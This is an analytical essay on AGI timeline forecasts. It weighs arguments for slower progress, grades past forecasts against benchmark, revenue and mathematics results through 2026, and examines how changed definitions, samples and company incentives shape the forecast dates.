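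### What happens when computing growth slows

Training compute for language models can't grow fivefold a year for much longer. If the cost of the largest training run triples every year, it will rise from $1 billion to about $240 billion in five years. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that power, chips and data would allow a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is 400 times as much as Grok 4 used in 2025, and at fivefold annual growth developers would reach that size in early 2029.

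The panel seems to expect a slowdown. Its median expert forecast that AI would use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times the level at the time of the forecast. That means growth of just under 50% a year over five years. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, close to their past rate, total AI computing in the United States would grow only about twofold a year. Companies could use a larger share of it for training or build abroad, but sustaining fivefold annual growth that way would be hard.

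A forecaster who thinks current methods will fall short by 2030 can therefore reach a much later date. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than developers will have at the start of 2030. The wait depends on what happens to both training compute and algorithms:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 | 2032 |
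| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 | 2034 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 11.8 | 2041 |
| 1.5-fold | None | 17.0 | 2047 |

The slowdown in compute adds only two years by itself. A date in the 2040s also requires progress in algorithms to slow sharply. This could happen, because researchers need chips to test new methods and many improvements only show their value in large models. But METR's report on Anthropic is evidence against it, because it found that progress sped up for reasons other than growth in training compute.

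Limits on compute, data and money have also not caused an early slowdown so far. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, predicted in 2025 that larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more thinking time and better tools for agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. In October, he found that all four still were (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That finding covers only the first half of the forecast period, and the case for a slowdown is mostly about later years.

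### Experiments that AI can't hurry

In 2023, Ege Erdil's median forecast was that AI able to do nearly all remote jobs was forty years away. He has moved from Epoch AI to Google DeepMind, and his median for full automation is now 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. This is a feedback loop in which AI makes better use of a fixed supply of chips and data, producing better AI that repeats the process. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

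Erdil doesn't dispute that AI speeds up AI research, but he doubts the evidence shows that this feedback loop would continue through many tenfold gains before running out. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that friction may keep faster research from becoming an intelligence explosion.

Experiments could limit the loop. Suppose researchers spend 80% of a project thinking and writing code and 20% waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, the project goes only about five times faster, because the waiting takes as long as before.

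With almost unlimited labor, though, researchers could analyze each result more thoroughly, stop bad runs early and choose smaller tests, so they would spend less time waiting too. How much less depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, and sometimes they predict badly. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size came partly from very small models, and developers followed it for two years before DeepMind corrected it. A much smarter researcher might have noticed the mistake sooner, but would still have needed training runs to check.

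Kokotajlo accepts some uncertainty about how much automation would speed up progress, but he expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI research is fully automated. Although their medians differ, he and Erdil both think society needs a serious plan even if the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 is only one in five, which is roughly Erdil's estimate.

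Outside AI research, physical processes limit how fast progress can happen. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter who designs it. Factories need machinery, permits and electricity, and replacing manual labor requires a very large number of robots. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. He still expects full automation to come more than a decade after those robots.

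This gap is reasonable for full automation, but it shouldn't delay AGI as the panel defined it, because that definition excludes physical work. The shortage of robots is therefore not a reason to expect the panel's AGI in 2050.

### A useful technology that people adopt slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus mainly on AI's effects, though they are often cited for long timelines. *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025, distinguishes the invention of new methods from their development into products and their slow adoption by people and institutions. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model, for example, still has to test it on its own patients and change how staff work.

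They still think AI is important. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI's likely effect to that of the industrial revolution and rejects the label of AI skeptic. He also states the theory's limits more clearly than many people who cite it. He says it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI improving itself. Even then, he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

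Figures on AI use partly support him. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates but 16.2% across the global South. Most use is also light. Karpathy guesses that only about 20 million people use the strongest public models for complex projects. The panel's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the share when the forecast was made.

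These numbers can also support the opposite view. ChatGPT was less than four years old, and few earlier technologies reached nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people so quickly. Adoption may also speed up as AI becomes more capable. A company has to reorganize its work around a chatbot, but an AI that could learn a job by reading the company's files and asking colleagues would need less help than a new employee. New companies could also start with AI workers and take customers from those that had not adapted. Laws and liability would still slow adoption in medicine or aviation, but much less in software.

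AI companies are the least affected by slow adoption. They have the newest models, employees who want to use them and few rules about how to do research. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher, unless it left the companies short of revenue to pay for chips. Slow adoption could delay AGI in fields where models need years of real use to become reliable. Self-driving cars are an example, because developers had to collect driving experience slowly to avoid killing people.

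### What interest rates say about explosive growth

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used bond prices to infer whether investors expected advanced AI soon. They argued that if investors did, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect AI to make them much richer within ten years have less reason to save now, as do people who expect it to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer savers more. But the real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was below 2% at the time.

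The standard formula for this relationship is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer consumption now to later, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%.

This sounds like very strong evidence against short timelines, but investors don't have to be certain either way. Suppose consumption will grow 2% a year for the next decade unless AI causes a boom, in which case it will grow 2% a year for five years and then 30% a year for five. With the same values of *ρ* and *θ*, the ten-year rate depends on how likely investors think the boom is:

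| Chance of a boom | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A 10% chance of an enormous boom raises the interest rate by less than a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors did not think explosive growth was likely, but weak evidence of whether they gave it a 10% chance. The example also assumes that bondholders share in the boom. Someone who expects most of the gains to go to the owners of AI companies has less reason to stop saving.

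Interest rates reflect what investors believe, and investors may not have thought much about AGI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who knows better could profit by betting on higher rates. That is true in principle, but such a bet can lose money for years before it pays off, and the winnings might be of little use if AI has by then made everyone rich or killed everyone.

The argument also applies only to growth. If Narayanan is right about adoption, AGI could arrive in 2030 and hardly affect consumption for another decade. An investor who expected that would have no more reason to demand high interest rates than one who expected AGI in 2060.

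## How the forecasts have scored so far

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast's dates have passed. But many AGI forecasters have also predicted things one to three years ahead, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, and those results are now known. On the whole, AI's abilities improved faster than forecasters expected, as in Steinhardt's contest. The largest errors were in mathematics.

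### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, out of 172. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

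| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models raised all four scores. Both groups erred mostly by underestimating how fast those models would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 500 by the experts' figures and about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

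Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters came closer on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters may expect less change than experts do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology stalls but less accurate when it advances quickly.

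Expecting little change worked well in most of the tournament, where many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that everything would stay the same or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend.

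### A one-year test in 2025

The people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest expected much faster progress. It asked for predictions about the end of 2025, and 421 people responded, mostly after seeing it on X or in the site's newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
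|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
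| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except for a large miss on Cybench and an overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents reasonably expected rapid progress on SWE-bench because companies train their models specifically to do well on it, but they overshot.

The survey's combined forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterward, so the errors nearly canceled out when the two groups were combined.

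Revenue was harder to predict. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with between 70% and 87% of the ranges for each benchmark, so respondents had a fairly good sense of how uncertain their benchmark forecasts were.

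The survey's respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised both ratings. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many had doubted that models could give useful help to people without expert training.

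### The expert panel falls behind

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel started in the summer of 2025, when reasoning models were already improving quickly. In October 2026, Todd, who is a member, compared forecasts by the panel and others with what had happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
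| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

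Todd had not expected a FrontierMath score of 97% until 2030. Programming forecasts varied widely around the median. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. AI has already scored 53%, so even this optimistic quarter may have underestimated the pace of progress.

FrontierMath forecasts varied with who made them. Around the start of 2025, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey predicted a score of 40% by the end of that year. In August, with more evidence available, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel predicted even lower scores. The AI Digest respondents were less experienced on average, but most already expected AI to advance quickly, and on FrontierMath it did.

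Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast or return to the older, slower trend, so he often predicted something in between, but it stayed fast. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling at the same pace, it will reach 8%, 16% and then 32%. Someone who expects it to gain two percentage points each time will predict 10% instead of 32%. The doubling has to stop as the score approaches 100%, but by then the linear forecast is far too low.

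By contrast, his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 now looks somewhat high, though the actual figure could still fall within his range.

### Mathematics: forecast for 2054, solved in 2026

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. Researchers in the 2023 survey had said 27 years, or about 2050, so the forecast seems to have moved slightly later even though AI was getting better at mathematics.

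The expert panel was more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), the panel's own report, covers 277 experts who answered a question about the Millennium Prize problems in August and September 2025. Their median answer was a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

It happened on September 8, 2026, about a year after the panel's forecast. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids flow, a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this could happen or whether such a flow must stay smooth. In the proof's example, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals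 inward, spinning faster as its core shrinks.

The proof surprised OpenAI's own researchers. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems on September 1. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for about 88 hours, using millions of dollars of computing. Writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important by an AI so far, by a significant margin.

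There is a dispute about how much people contributed to the result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said OpenAI started only after hearing about their work, and that he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI said its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

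This matters for credit but hardly affects the forecasts, because a second result followed within three months. On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper to explain them. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed it the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Anthropic's model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That would count as substantial help under the panel's question, even if the survey question is read as requiring AI to work alone.

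If a researcher with a median of 2054 thought the chance of a solution was the same each year until one came, that researcher gave it about a 4% chance by September 2026. On the same assumption, the panel's 60% by 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year. Most of the forecasters probably expected the yearly chance to rise over time, which would make their true figures for 2026 lower. One miss at such odds wouldn't prove much, but the same people had also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and forecasters in 2022 had underestimated progress on the Olympiad.

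Todd explains that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many people shared that view, which is one version of the argument that AI will meet obstacles nobody has noticed yet. The gap turned out to be small in mathematics. But mathematics suits current methods unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, so the gap may be wider where nobody can check the answer.

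### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many predictions with specific dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, compared them with events and gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third.

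Across all categories, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, or 75% if every prediction counts equally instead of every category. The score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, far behind the scenario's 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the scenario predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, because that curve contained an error.

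By July, newer data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year. Stretching it from its publication in April 2025 gives these dates:

| Pace compared with the scenario | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
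| 75% | summer 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 90% | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |

This is only arithmetic, and it assumes the later part of the story will run at the same relative speed as the part already tested. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which moved their version of the first row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Progress at 65% to 90% of the scenario's pace is a good result for a scenario that its authors considered fast. They graded themselves, but this is less of a problem because they published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

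Some of the grades depend on quantities that nobody can measure well. In February, the authors judged that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues judged it to be five months ahead. Revenue is a more reliable test, and the scenario's forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month.

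### Predictions that came too early

Forecasters have also expected too much, most often when they predicted that AI would take over a job. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with three forecasts for 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. Of the ledger's five settled forecasts, only the one predicting a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true.

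Five forecasts are too few to show how often company leaders are right, especially since these were chosen for the ledger because they were the loudest. Altman's is also hard to grade, because programmers were using agents every day by the end of 2025. Todd is less critical, and thinks a listener who was told "six months" and assumed six to 18 would have done pretty well. That rule works for Amodei's kind of claim about software, but Hinton's forecast would still have been wrong.

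Self-driving cars are the best-known case. In April 2019, Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla opened its first small robotaxi service in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in each car. Waymo had carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, but it expanded city by city. A car must do more than drive well nearly all the time to replace a driver, and rare situations took years to master.

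Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters predicted. This counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment by now, but it can't show that forecasts of AI's abilities were too aggressive, because companies may take years to use what AI can do.

Forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how quickly it would automate whole occupations. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel making a similar point, that models become more impressive at the speed short timelines imply but more useful at the speed long timelines imply. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because customers paid for AI sooner than even enthusiasts expected, and they presumably found it useful.

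### Who has done best, and what it proves about AGI

No forecaster has a long enough record on AI to stand clearly above the rest. The AI Digest survey has the best public ranking, but it had only eleven questions, and only ten remained after OpenAI dropped one of its risk categories during the year. Ajeya Cotra came third. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that three of his colleagues ranked 10th, 16th and 41st (Kokotajlo) out of 413. If rankings were pure luck, three people chosen in advance would all finish in the top tenth only once in a thousand tries. But these were the staff members who agreed to share their names, and people who do badly are less likely to agree.

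Experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, though on only four tests. Todd finds that experts also beat superforecasters in the newer forecasts, with the public well behind the experts. His own formal record covers five forecasts. Three results fell within his ranges, and in the other two AI advanced far more than he predicted.

Being right about benchmarks does not necessarily mean being right about AGI. The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmarks well and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, so Lifland notes that, taken naively, their record puts HLMI on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it sooner. Their average was slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.39).

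Benchmark results can favor one forecaster over another only if the two predicted different results. Lifland and Ege Erdil expected similar benchmark scores, but their AGI dates were decades apart because Erdil thought high scores were weaker evidence that AGI was near. The scores were roughly what both expected, so neither had a reason to change his date. But anyone whose long timeline depended on slow progress in mathematics or coding should have shortened it considerably by now.

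In Zhang and colleagues' survey, researchers' dates for narrow milestones didn't correlate with their dates for HLMI, so a forecast that was 28 years too late for a Millennium problem doesn't imply that forecasts for HLMI are 28 years too late. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions with known answers was also unrelated to their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

Benchmark scores may be easier to reach and to predict than AGI, because companies can aim at a score and forecasters can extend its past trend. RE-Bench consists of seven separate problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many connected projects and millions of lines of code. An AI could therefore score above the expert level on RE-Bench and still be unable to run a research project.

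A more direct test comes in 2030, when more of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. Otherwise, the question will hardly separate the two groups, since both thought he probably wouldn't.

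## Other causes of the revision: changed questions, changed samples and incentives

In the summer of 2022, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Different people made these two forecasts, about different events, so the 33-year difference is not a revision of a single forecast. Critics also suspect that money or imitation has led recent forecasters to give earlier dates.

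### Easier milestones get earlier dates

Today's shortest dates are for the least demanding milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | 50% date (year of forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Every occupation, including manual ones | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, including manual ones | 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
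| The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes this century (2026) |
| Top-expert AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as the top human experts | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | 2027 (2026) |
| Automated Coder | Programming at a leading AI company | 2027 to 2030 (August 2026) |

An AI could pass the last two tests without being able to teach a class or fix a boiler. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about timelines. They note that even for a single definition, the framing of the question can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years.

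Some forecasters have dated several milestones, which helps measure how much the choice of milestone affects the date. In January 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for the Automated Coder and the start of 2035 for top-expert AI. Kokotajlo's medians for the same milestones were late 2029 and the end of 2030. Their dates for the easier milestone are only one to three years earlier because both expect automated research to produce the remaining abilities quickly. Someone who doubts that could accept 2027 as the date for automated AI research and still expect HLMI in the 2040s.

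The researchers in the old surveys didn't consider automating AI research easier than reaching HLMI. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected a machine that could do an AI researcher's job around 2125, long after HLMI. A forecast of 2027 for that milestone is almost a century earlier. The size of the gap means little, since the 2016 answers contradict each other, but it shows that comparing forecasts of the same milestone doesn't always make the revision smaller.

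Since August, Lifland and colleagues have also left possible slowdowns out of their forecasts, which makes their dates somewhat earlier.

Comparisons that keep the milestone fixed give very different amounts of movement:

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers on HLMI, then the AI Futures Project on the Superhuman AI Researcher | 2060 (2022) | 2027 (November 2026) | 33 |
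| Surveyed researchers, HLMI | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | 13 |
| Surveyed researchers, FAOL | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) | 48 |
| Metaculus, AGI | about 2070 (2020) | about 2033 (early 2026) | 37 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2050 (July 2022) | mid-2033 (April 2026) | about 17 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2029 (early 2022) | mid-2029 (April 2026) | about 0 |

Sarma and colleagues point out that Metaculus sets a lower standard for AGI than many definitions do, because its questions need a verifiable test. This helps explain why its date is earlier than the surveys' 2047. It can't explain a 37-year shift, since an unchanged standard should affect the first forecast as much as the last.

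### The same people over eight years

Kokotajlo already expected AGI by 2029 in early 2022, a few months before the surveyed researchers said 2060. Anyone who compares that survey with his present view is mostly measuring a disagreement that existed at the time. To find out whether people changed their minds, we have to follow individuals. The AI Futures Project has published both men's past medians for AGI:

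| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

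Kokotajlo's two oldest medians are the group's guesses. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave a 40% chance of HLMI by then. If the yearly chance were constant, the medians would be about 2061 and 2047, a little earlier than the group guessed. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. But his AGI median was 2029 the following summer, so forecasting a different event made little difference. Most of his revision therefore happened during 2020, the year of the scaling laws and GPT-3, and his median has since moved back and forth within a range of about four years.

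Lifland's recorded revisions all came after 2021, and he gave reasons for most of them. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased toward them. He moved his forecast to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, and GPT-4 probably prompted his next revision, to 2038. In 2025 he moved his forecast later, from 2031 to 2035, mainly because he and his colleagues had corrected their model.

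Erdil has long expected AGI later than either of them, but his forecast has also moved earlier. He previously gave 2063 for the automation of nearly all remote jobs, and now gives 2040 for full automation, which is a harder milestone.

A chart from April 2026 tracks more people in this way. It includes forecasters who had given at least two dated forecasts of when AI will be able to automate most purely cognitive work, with some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their forecasts earlier. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

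The chart is rough. People defined AGI differently, sometimes from one forecast to the next, and its maker was generous about which definitions were similar enough to include. The maker also rounded the forecasts to four dates and had to guess some of the ranges. People who haven't changed their minds may be less likely to publish a second forecast, so the chart probably exaggerates how much forecasters change their views.

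Still, the same people changed their forecasts over time, in both directions. This is hard to explain if the dates are earlier only because more excitable people have joined the debate. There is less evidence about whether ordinary researchers changed their forecasts. The new venues don't explain the earlier dates in the 2023 survey, but the 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues asked again in 2019 gave, if anything, later dates than before.

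### What company leaders forecast and what they gain

By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Amodei has been the most specific. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, so in 2027 or at the start of 2028.

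These forecasts are hard to score because they rarely include a probability. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, notes that some of the company's phrases, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, but others do not. The post forecasts that the prediction will be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027, but that by early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that take a company's own engineers a full day. AI has passed that point on METR's tests, but apparently not on OpenAI's internal work.

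Leaders of AI companies benefit from short timelines partly because investors pay more for profits that come sooner. Suppose the arrival of AGI will make a company worth $3 trillion, and investors discount future money by 15% a year. The company is worth about $1.7 trillion today if AGI is four years away, but about $0.2 trillion if it is 19 years away. Short timelines also help a company recruit staff and get governments' attention.

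This incentive was especially strong for Anthropic in the fall of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, it began presenting its shares to investors on November 10, five days after METR published its report on the company. Less than three weeks later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a public company worth $1 trillion.

Spending on data centers may be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, though it looks like better evidence than talk because companies lose money if they are wrong. In 2025 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues warn that the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts justify each other. A company may also spend heavily because it can't risk letting a competitor reach AGI first, whatever it believes about the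 date.

Companies can influence the evidence too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This is a good reason to be wary of the score, but it can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which outside mathematicians checked.

Salesmanship alone doesn't explain the leaders' behavior very well. In 2025 Amodei moved his predicted dates later, though someone only trying to sell would have kept them early. Such a person would also avoid predictions for early 2027, because investors who bought shares in November 2026 would learn within months whether they were true. Amodei has since delayed a training run by six weeks, which is a larger sacrifice than issuing a warning, though not a very large one. Some people, including Hinton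 and Kokotajlo, left jobs at AI companies and kept their short timelines.

The leaders may be sincere but biased. Someone who has spent years building a company around the arrival of AGI has strong reason to notice evidence for it before evidence against it.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults:

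| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the method. In August, 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll, and 10,980 adults answered through an opt-in online panel. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the adults' 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

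When the pollster repeated the survey with different adults in late September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem two weeks earlier, which may explain the rise.

The staff have a financial interest in the company's success, but they had little reason to promote it in an internal poll. The two groups also largely agreed about what AI can do now, and people who wanted to promote their product would presumably have exaggerated that too. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, a prediction unlikely to help sell the product.

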